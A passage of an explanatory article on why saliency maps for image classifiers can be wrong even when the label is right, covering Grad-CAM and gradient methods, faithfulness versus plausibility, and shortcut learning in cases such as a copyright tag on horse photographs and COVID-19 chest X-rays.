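# How saliency maps can be wrong when the image classifier is right: spurious pixels, adversarial manipulation and input error

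## Saliency maps and the two ways they can be wrong

A saliency map is an image-sized array of scores meant to show how much each pixel or region of a picture mattered to a neural network's prediction. Software usually draws it as a heat map on top of the picture, with the highest scores in red. If a network labels a photograph "fish", red on the fish suggests that the label is well founded, while red on the angler suggests a problem.

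Saliency maps exist because nobody can find the reason for a label by inspecting the many millions of adjustable numbers an image classifier may contain. A separate calculation produces the map after the network has given its answer, so the map can be wrong even when the answer is correct. It can be wrong in two ways. It can misrepresent what the network's output depended on, or it can highlight something other than what a person expects to matter. Researchers have often treated these as the same fault, which has caused much of the confusion about saliency maps.

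### What a convolutional network computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the photograph. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative sum with zero. The results form a new grid, called an activation map, with high values wherever the photograph contains the pattern the filter detects, such as a horizontal edge.

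Each layer of the network has many filters and so produces many activation maps, which are the input to the next layer. Pooling steps between the layers shrink the maps. Late in the network, a single filter may respond to something as complex as an ear or a wheel, but by then the maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network used in many saliency experiments, the maps in the last convolutional layer are 14 by 14 cells.

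The final layers combine these activation maps into one number per class, the class score $S_c$. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, has a thousand of them. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities,

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k},$$

and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Most methods for making maps work from the score and ignore the probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen.

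### How three kinds of map are made

The gradient map goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a case in which importance is easy to see, a score that is just a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$. A pixel with a large weight matters a lot, and a pixel with a weight near zero hardly matters. The score of a deep network is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it well enough, and the weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score at $I_0$. For a grey image the map is therefore

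$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I_0}.$$

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three values at each pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, so the map takes very little computation.

A gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, which can differ from how much each pixel contributed to the score. Suppose the score is the sum of two pixel values, capped at 1, and both pixels have the value 1. Slightly changing either pixel leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank at the only two pixels that produced the score. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes this as the saturation problem.

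Gradient times input is a small modification that asks about contribution. It multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the score were a weighted sum, these products and the constant $b_c$ would add up to it exactly, so each product could count as one pixel's share. For example, if two pixels have weights 3 and 0.5 and values 0 and 10, the gradient map scores the first pixel six times as high as the second, while gradient times input gives the first pixel 0 and the second 5. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and the second measures each pixel's share of the score. Gradient times input always gives a pixel whose value is zero a score of zero, however sensitive the network is to it. Which shade counts as zero depends on how the images were prepared.

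Such choices are unavoidable because no method is free of assumptions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input. They add that a heat map means little until one knows which assumptions produced it. Even when nothing has gone wrong, different methods can produce different maps for the same prediction. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1, unrelated ones 0).

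Grad-CAM, the method in most of the experiments with people, gives up fine detail. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that the filters there respond to meaningful parts of objects while the grid still preserves their position. The method first measures how strongly the class score $y^c$ reacts to each cell of the activation map $A^k$, and averages over all $Z$ cells to get one weight for the whole map:

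$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the activation maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

A toy network with two activation maps of 2 by 2 cells shows the arithmetic. Let the weights be 0.5 and 1. Then

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

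The first filter responded twice as strongly as the second, but its weight is half as large, so the two corners end up equally bright. The ReLU changes nothing here because no cell is negative. If there were a third activation map with a 3 in the top right cell and a weight of −1, that cell would come to −3, the ReLU would turn it into 0, and the finished map would look the same as before. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to remove negative cells because these probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without the ReLU their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. But this also means a viewer cannot tell a region that counted against the class from a region that had no bearing on it.

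The averaging also loses information. The weight of 0.5 could come from four gradients of 0.5, or from a gradient of 2 in any one cell and zero in the other three, and the map would be the same in every case.

Finally, software stretches the small grid to the size of the picture. If the grid is 14 by 14 and the picture is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM maps typically show soft blobs.

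### Right and wrong labels, accurate and inaccurate maps

A prediction can be right or wrong, and its saliency map can be accurate or inaccurate, which gives four combinations. In *Trustworthy Convolutional Neural Networks*, Halliwell and Lecue (2020) describe these combinations and try to find out how often each occurs. They call a map accurate when it highlights the object and inaccurate when it highlights pixels outside the object.

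They compared an ordinary VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, with a version in which they had retrained one convolutional layer. The retraining added a penalty meant to discourage inaccurate maps when the label was correct and accurate maps when it was incorrect. They showed 29 users photographs, each with one map from each network, and asked which map best highlighted the object. Users could also answer that they could not distinguish the maps or that the maps looked the same. The results for the comparison that used Grad-CAM in the retraining are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

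| Label | Map, as users judged it | Ordinary VGG-16 | Retrained VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accurate | 18% (7–28%) | 44% (30–58%) |
| Wrong | Accurate | 16% (6–26%) | 16% (6–26%) |
| Right | Inaccurate | 44% (30–58%) | 22% (10–33%) |
| Wrong | Inaccurate | 16% (6–26%) | 12% (3–21%) |

For the ordinary network, a correct label with an inaccurate map was by far the most common outcome, at 44% of the images. Halliwell and Lecue did not find this surprising, because ordinary training rewards correct labels regardless of the map.

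The 44% figure is much less precise than it looks. An interval from 30 to 58% fits a sample of around fifty images, so 44% would be about 22 photographs. A more serious problem is that users chose the better of two maps, and nobody asked them whether a given map missed the object. In the table, the ordinary network has inaccurate maps on 60% of the images (44 plus 16), and the retrained network has accurate maps on exactly 60% (44 plus 16). Likewise, the ordinary network's maps are accurate on 34% of the images, and the retrained network's are inaccurate on 34%. Apparently one network's map counted as inaccurate whenever users preferred the other's, and the remaining 6% are presumably the images on which they preferred neither. The 44% therefore measures how often the ordinary network had the label right but lost the comparison of maps, and some of the losing maps may have covered the object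 quite well.

The study shows that a prediction can be correct while its saliency map highlights pixels outside the object, and that people notice this when they have a competing map beside it. It gives no usable estimate of how often this happens.

Halliwell and Lecue's definition of an inaccurate saliency map is also a problem. They took highlighting outside the object as a sign that training had given the network poor parameters. In a footnote, they allowed that the saliency method might be at fault instead, but they put that possibility aside. If a network does recognise trains by the rails, their definition would count a map that highlights the rails as inaccurate, even though the map correctly shows what a questionable network is using.

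Saliency maps have been judged by how well they highlight the object since they were first introduced. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one could expect the most influential pixels to match the object's location, and they entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where the task was to draw a box around the object. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, who unlike them had trained on object locations. Selvaraju and colleagues also required a good visual explanation to localise the predicted category. This standard is reasonable for a method meant to find objects. Whether an explanation should meet it depends on what the network actually does, which is usually what the person looking at the map is trying to find out.

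### Faithful and plausible

*Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog lying by a copy of Molnar's book, which VGG-16 labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The Grad-CAM map highlighted only the area of the book. Perhaps something about the book raised the score for "greyhound", or perhaps the dog raised it and Grad-CAM wrongly attributed the effect to the book. Nothing in the picture shows which happened, and the chapter concludes more generally that there is no ground truth for explanations.

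In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating two existing terms, "faithful" and "plausible". An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. A faithful saliency map correctly shows what the network's output depended on, while a plausible one highlights what a person expects to matter, usually the named object. Either property can occur without the other, so there are again four combinations. They don't match the four of Halliwell and Lecue, whose "accurate" is close to "plausible".

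A map can highlight the region a person would look at and also reflect what the network uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a network that reads hand signs. Its Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of the surroundings, which is about where a person would look. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order the map ranked them, the network's confidence fell about 2.6 times as fast as when they deleted pixels at random, so the output depended on the highlighted region.

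A saliency map can look absurd and still accurately show what the network relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found that its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps pointed to a real defect, as the network was mistaking female doctors for nurses. Its training pictures came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers balanced the sexes in the training set, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

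An unfaithful map can look sensible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes a case where a heat map highlights a lesion, but altering the highlighted region has little effect on the prediction. Such a map would falsely reassure a radiologist.

A map can also be neither. The sign language study used a random order of pixels as its control. Drawn as a map, that order would look like television static, and it bears no relation to what the network used.

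Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst of these. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An absurd explanation would make the judge suspicious.

People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings, including those from the 29 users above, measure plausibility instead. Better performance with an explanation is also weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would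 do their work better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided.

Measuring the overlap between a map and a hand-drawn outline has the same problem, because the outline reflects a human expectation. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this argument for medical images. A classifier may use both the lesion and other parts of the scan, so a map that concentrates more tightly on the lesion may leave out part of what the classifier used. For the brain scans in the paper's case study, earlier researchers had shown that information from outside the tumour is enough to predict its type.

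Something like this happened in the sign language study, which also tried Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ maps did worse on every measure of faithfulness, although they were compact, followed the fingers closely and would probably look better to most people. When the researchers masked everything outside the region Grad-CAM++ highlighted, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average, because it had been using the context that the maps left out. Both kinds of map still did clearly better than the random order, so it would be odd to simply call one faithful and the other unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

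### Three ways to a wrong map

The list of failures used here comes from Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, a paper for a conference on human-computer interaction. They mainly presented a training method that keeps Grad-CAM maps steady when the image is blurred or discoloured, but they also reviewed how explanations mislead people. They observed that "explanations can still be wrong despite the model predicting correctly", because the explanation may highlight spurious pixels, someone may have manipulated it, or the input may have been faulty. Such cases are "harder to detect" than those where the prediction is also wrong. A system can withhold the explanation when the model is likely to be in error, but this doesn't prevent it from showing a wrong explanation for a correct prediction.

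Zhang and colleagues list all three categories in one sentence and cite other work for the details. For spurious pixels they cite *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020), by Xinyang Zhang and colleagues. For manipulation they cite *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), by Dombrowski and colleagues, and *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou. For input error they cite *Show or Suppress?* (2021), by Wang, Zhang and Lim, on how to handle uncertain inputs when explaining a model. The first reference is a little surprising because it appeared at a computer security symposium, where papers usually deal with attackers, and spurious pixels can be highlighted without an attack. The three categories are best treated as causes that may overlap.

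They also usually differ in how the map is wrong. Spurious pixels are highlighted pixels that are not evidence for the class, so a map that shows them is normally implausible. If the network has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the data but isn't part of the class, the map is faithful and the problem is in the network, as with the doctors and nurses. If the network ignored those pixels, the map is also unfaithful. The greyhound and the book could be examples of either case.

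Adversarial manipulation means deliberately changing the image or the network so that the map changes but the prediction stays the same. Critics usually call the resulting map unfaithful. They reason that if the image has barely changed and the prediction is the same, the network must have reached it in much the same way, so two very different maps cannot both be right. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption among those behind existing tests of faithfulness but do not defend it, and it is open to doubt for deep networks. The attacker also controls how plausible the map looks and may prefer one that looks normal.

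Input error is an unintended fault in the image or the measurement, such as blur, wrong white balance or sensor noise. The resulting map is usually implausible but may well be faithful. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the map for the label "fish" in a blurred photograph highlights the man in the picture. They say that such a map represents what the network treats as important in the blurred image, but they call it unfaithful because they use "faithful" to mean that a map agrees with the one the original network produces for the undamaged photograph. The quality of that reference map depends on the network and the saliency method used to produce it.

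## Irrelevant pixels that the network really relies on

A saliency map may highlight a watermark in the corner of a horse photograph because the network used the watermark to produce the label "horse". The label is correct and the map is faithful, but the network is at fault because it has learned a shortcut. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was watching his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

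### How training rewards a shortcut

Training changes a network's weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P_y$, where $P_y$ is the probability the network gives to a photograph's correct label $y$. This loss is close to zero when $P_y$ is close to 1.

The last layer shows most simply what this rewards. There the score of each class is a weighted sum of features, $S_c = \sum_j w_{cj} f_j$, where $f_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present. For the weight that connects a feature to the correct class, the derivative of the loss is

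$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{yj}} = -(1 - P_y)\, f_j .$$

Each training step moves the weight in the opposite direction, so the weight grows in proportion to $(1-P_y) f_j$, where $1-P_y$ is how far the predicted probability falls short of 1 and $f_j$ is how strongly the feature is present. The formula doesn't depend on whether the feature belongs to the horse. On photographs of other things, a matching formula reduces the weight between "horse" and whatever features are present, so a feature common to all photographs gains little. A watermark that appears almost only on horse photographs gains weight just as a mane does.

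The factor $(1-P_y)$ also shrinks the training steps once a shortcut has raised the probability of "horse". At 0.99, each step is a fiftieth of the size it would be at 0.5, so further training on those photographs does little to make the network learn the animal itself.

Testing does not normally expose the problem. The test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so the watermark is about as common in both, and every horse photograph the network recognises by its watermark counts as a correct answer.

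### A watermark on horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object. One was a convolutional network that started from weights learned on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches and passes them to a linear classifier. They were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above those without.)

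The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its entire score among the pixels. The convolutional network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest over a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed during years of use.

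Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed that the map was correct by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse".

The convolutional network's answer hardly changed when the tag was removed, so this famous example does not show a neural network relying on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which had already given it filters for similar animals. But the network did learn to treat strips of plain blue sky along the border as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had made the training photographs square by repeating the pixels along their borders, which for aeroplanes mostly produced such strips.

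They missed this when they looked through the maps by eye, and found it only after shrinking the maps to 20 by 20 cells and having a program group similar ones together. In one group of aeroplane maps, strips along the top and bottom borders were highlighted. Filling these strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other filling they tried, while uniform strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score of photographs of other things. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves. It was trained with a hinge loss, which, like cross-entropy, takes no account of where in the image the evidence lies.

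### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Shortcuts matter more when the label is a diagnosis. In 2020 several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negatives from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation by drawing positive images from a set of 408, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from a set of 112,120 from one American hospital. They trained convolutional networks on these images with cross-entropy, as the earlier groups had done.

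The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on new Spanish images but badly on images from elsewhere, although a single research team had published all the Spanish images.

DeGrave and colleagues made their saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a relative of gradient times input. For each pixel, it multiplies the derivative of the output by the difference between the pixel's value in the image and in a comparison image, then averages this product over many comparison images and many blends of the two images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as the image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to look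 for COVID-19.

To check the maps, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which divides them by about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their formula for the p-value, four of these patches had a larger effect than the letters in the negative image, and none did in the positive one. These results show that the letters mattered in this one pair of X-rays, but not how much they matter on average.

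The network kept half of its performance on the Spanish X-rays, but DeGrave and colleagues doubted that all of this came from signs of disease. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it as a shortcut in either. They concluded that only a minority of the performance reflected signs of disease. They also considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks generalised no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted as positive only those Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19.

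DeGrave thought such networks were probably rarely or never used clinically, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where he worked. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models. It also notes that shortcut learning occurs outside COVID-19 and that adding more data does not necessarily help.

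### How common shortcuts are in ImageNet

The horse and X-ray studies each concern a few classes. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for shortcuts on a larger scale. They call a visual feature *core* if it is always part of the object and *spurious* if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters.

They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which makes it resist tiny hostile changes to the image and tends to give it features that people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they multiplied the average strength of every last-layer feature by its weight for the class, and kept the five features with the largest products. For each feature, five crowd workers saw the five photographs in which it was strongest, with heat maps, and judged whether it lay on the main object, a separate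 object or the background. The majority decided. Of the 1,160 features, 160 were judged spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

The 93 classes are 40% of those Singla and Feizi studied, but this figure does not apply to ImageNet as a whole, because they chose classes on which several networks did especially well or especially badly. Their choice of network may also inflate the count. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet classifiers, cites earlier work in which adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features.

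The next step was therefore to test ordinary networks. For each feature, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of the class in which it was strongest and added noise only where it was active:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $m$ is a map of the feature with values between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$ a person can easily recognise the picture. Without noise, an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled 95.4% of the drake photographs correctly. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

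In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core one. The test also used the photographs in which each feature stood out most. More convincing evidence is that, across four ordinary networks, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on core regions did. Singla and Feizi found this unsurprising, because ordinary training does not require a network to distinguish the two.

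More recent work has found similar reliance in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reported on every ImageNet class, then examined several hundred images with high scores for reliance on the surroundings. Common causes were a second object that often appears with the object being classified and the presence of people, on whom the models tended to focus instead.

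*SpurLens* (2025) tested language models that also accept images, using 100 ImageNet classes from an earlier benchmark of spurious features. It used a language model to list 32 possible cues for each class, then measured how much better each tested model recognised the object when a cue was present. For the tench, a freshwater fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, the largest gap was 22 points for Llama 3.2, with reeds as the cue, 18 points for LLaVA 1.6, with a fishing rod as the cue, and 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini. Chance probably exaggerates these figures, because each is the largest among many candidates and is based on groups of only 50 pictures. Still, the gaps vary a lot between models, which suggests that the photographs alone do not determine how heavily a model relies on a cue.

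### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks can also classify images confidently from scattered pixels in which people see nothing recognizable, unlike watermarks, water or fishing rods. They call this *overinterpretation*. Unlike a network that overfits, which learns peculiarities of its training images and then does badly on the test, an overinterpreting network can do very well on the test.

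A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's probability for its label above a chosen threshold when every other pixel is set to an average value. A program finds one by removing pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least. At a threshold of 99%, these subsets averaged less than 5% of the image for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

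Carter and colleagues then kept the last 5% of pixels in every image, blanked the rest, and measured accuracy. These are the results for ResNet20, a small convolutional network:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
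| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

Four people classified 100 images reduced to the selected pixels, with an average accuracy of 19.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Since new networks could learn from the selected pixels alone, Carter and colleagues concluded that these pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the benchmark. But the first network's prediction guided the selection, so the pattern of surviving pixels may encode that prediction, and the new networks may instead have learned this code. In a related test, a ResNet18 network labelled 94.8% of its own reduced images correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on full images from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. So networks with nearly the same accuracy can respond to quite different pixels.

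The ImageNet examples are easier to interpret. The network Inception v3 needed about 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. A map that highlighted these pixels would look wrong even if it correctly showed what was enough for the label. But the sufficient pixels are not necessarily the only ones the network used, and the pizza itself may have contributed when the network classified the full photograph.

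### Does a map that misses the object have to be wrong?

People who see a correct label and a highlight on the background often conclude that the map is wrong. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The network labelled the photograph correctly.
2. A network that labels a photograph correctly does so by using the object.
3. An accurate map highlights what the network used.
4. This map highlights something other than the object.
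5. Therefore the map is inaccurate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone can check the label and the position of the highlight. An accurate map highlights what the network used, because that is what "faithful" means. But the premise that a correct label must come from the object is false, as the drake and the X-rays show. Defining an accurate map as one that highlights the object, as Halliwell and Lecue did, would repair the argument, but the conclusion would then be only that the map is implausible.

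Suppose a network labels a photograph "sled dog" and the map highlights the snow. This is plausible, since Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by snow. If replacing the snow with a lawn changes the label, the network needed the snow and the map correctly highlighted it. If the label stays the same, the dog alone is enough to produce it, but the snow may still have raised the label's score in the original photograph.

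Some pixels outside the object are relevant, and people use context too. Carter and colleagues suspect that their four participants beat guessing because a patch of blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. The sufficient pixels for a giant panda included bamboo, and few people would object to a map that highlights it. Singla and Feizi would call both the bamboo and the water around a drake spurious, because neither is part of the animal, although water does make a duck more likely. Such associations are useful in practice only if they hold where people use the network. The copyright tag is useless outside the collection it came from. Water is a useful cue for most ducks, though not for one on a lawn.

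Even an association that holds everywhere can mislead a physician. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. "The shortcut is not wrong per se," he said, but a physician expects the result to reflect disease processes visible in the image. A physician who already knows the patient's age might then count age twice.

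A photograph can have more than one set of pixels responsible for its label, contrary to another assumption of the argument. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal combinations that gave a VGG network at least 90% of its original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten or fewer patches were enough, at most about a fifth of the area. Some photographs had several such regions, including a picture of a goldfinch in which three different regions were each enough for the network to label it "goldfinch" confidently.

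It is unclear how common this is, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports an average of almost two regions per photograph when regions are not allowed to overlap, but its breakdown of the same search gives one region in 79% of photographs, two in 15% and more in about 3%, an average of about 1.2. Even by the breakdown, about 18% of photographs have more than one sufficient region. For these, a map that highlights only the background or only the object may be incomplete without being false.

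Shitole and colleagues proposed showing such alternatives in a *structured attention graph*. At the top are up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each are versions with one more patch removed, labelled with the network's remaining confidence, so a viewer can see which combinations of patches matter. Sixty students, each given one of three kinds of explanation, predicted which of two partly covered photographs the network would label more confidently. Those with the graphs got 8.6 of 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM maps and 5 expected from guessing. The graphs took longer to read, and clicking on an answer highlighted the relevant parts of the graph, which helped. But the result suggests that one ordinary map gives people little idea of what the network would do if part of the picture were missing.

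### Repairing the network

When the map is faithful, correcting only the map would hide the classifier's fault. If someone had adjusted the saliency method until it highlighted horses, the Fisher vector classifier would still have relied on the copyright tag, and nobody would have had a reason to look for it. Carter and colleagues make the same objection to methods that favour maps people find sensible.

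The most direct fix is to change the data, for example by removing the tag from the horse photographs or adding it to photographs of other classes. For X-rays, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each hospital supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They had found that better data made a large difference, while changing the network architecture made very little.

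If the data cannot be changed, training can penalise reliance on regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). In simplified form, the loss for one image becomes

$$L = -\log P_y + \lambda \sum_i \Big(A_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log P_k\Big)^2 ,$$

where $A_i$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second grows when small changes to marked pixels would alter the predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. With the copyright tag marked, a network would pay a price for responding to it and would have more reason to learn the horse.

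The drawback, as Carter and colleagues point out, is that somebody has to mark the pixels. Singla and Feizi's method reduces this work considerably. Five workers judged each of 1,160 features, making 5,800 judgments in all, and the feature maps then supplied approximate masks for 52,521 images. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most of the workers who checked the masks agreed that they stayed on the same visual feature from the strongest examples to the weakest. Singla and Feizi suggested using such masks in training but tested only existing networks.

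The penalty cannot correct a shortcut that nobody has noticed, such as the strips of sky above the aeroplanes. Some shortcuts also have no specific location in the image to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that the sharpness and contrast of whole X-rays could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

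Because the penalty relies on gradients, it also suffers from the saturation problem. If the score has levelled off because the tag is present, the penalty is close to zero, even though removing the tag would change the label. To find out whether such training has worked, one has to remove or move the suspect feature and see whether the prediction changes. Tighter maps on medical scans, or user ratings like those that favoured Halliwell and Lecue's retrained network, cannot show that it has.

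Carter and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no marking. They blanked a random 20% of the pixels in every image during both training and testing, hoping to disrupt fragile patterns. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with blur, noise and other damage. The sufficient subsets also became larger, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people classify larger subsets more accurately. Blanking pixels would do little against the copyright tag, however, since a tag missing a fifth of its pixels is still easy to recognise.

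## Highlighted pixels that the network ignores or that carry no evidence

A saliency map can highlight the background even when the network has not relied on a shortcut. Sometimes the highlighted pixels had no effect on the label, and the error comes from the saliency method alone. In other cases the network did use the pixels, but they are not evidence for the class, and it is a mistake to read the map as if they were.

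### Highlights on an area the network cannot use

It is normally hard to prove that a network ignored part of a picture, so Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of any picture. They modified VGG-16 so that its last activation maps, each 14 by 14 cells, go straight into a layer with a separate weight for every cell. They held the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores.

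The network can still use more than the top five fourteenths of the picture. Each cell in the last layer responds to a patch much larger than the 16 by 16 pixels it covers on the finished map, so cells in the fifth row take in pixels well below them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back and found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, cannot affect the network's output. Any highlight in those rows is an error, even if a person would expect one there. The network labelled 66.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. The researchers think the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually show the object in the centre.

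They then made two sets of 100 test pictures, each showing two animals of the same class, with one of them in the dead zone. For one set they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. For the other they asked an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. To measure the error, they divided the strength of the map in the dead zone by the strength of the whole map:

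$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{dead}}\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert},$$

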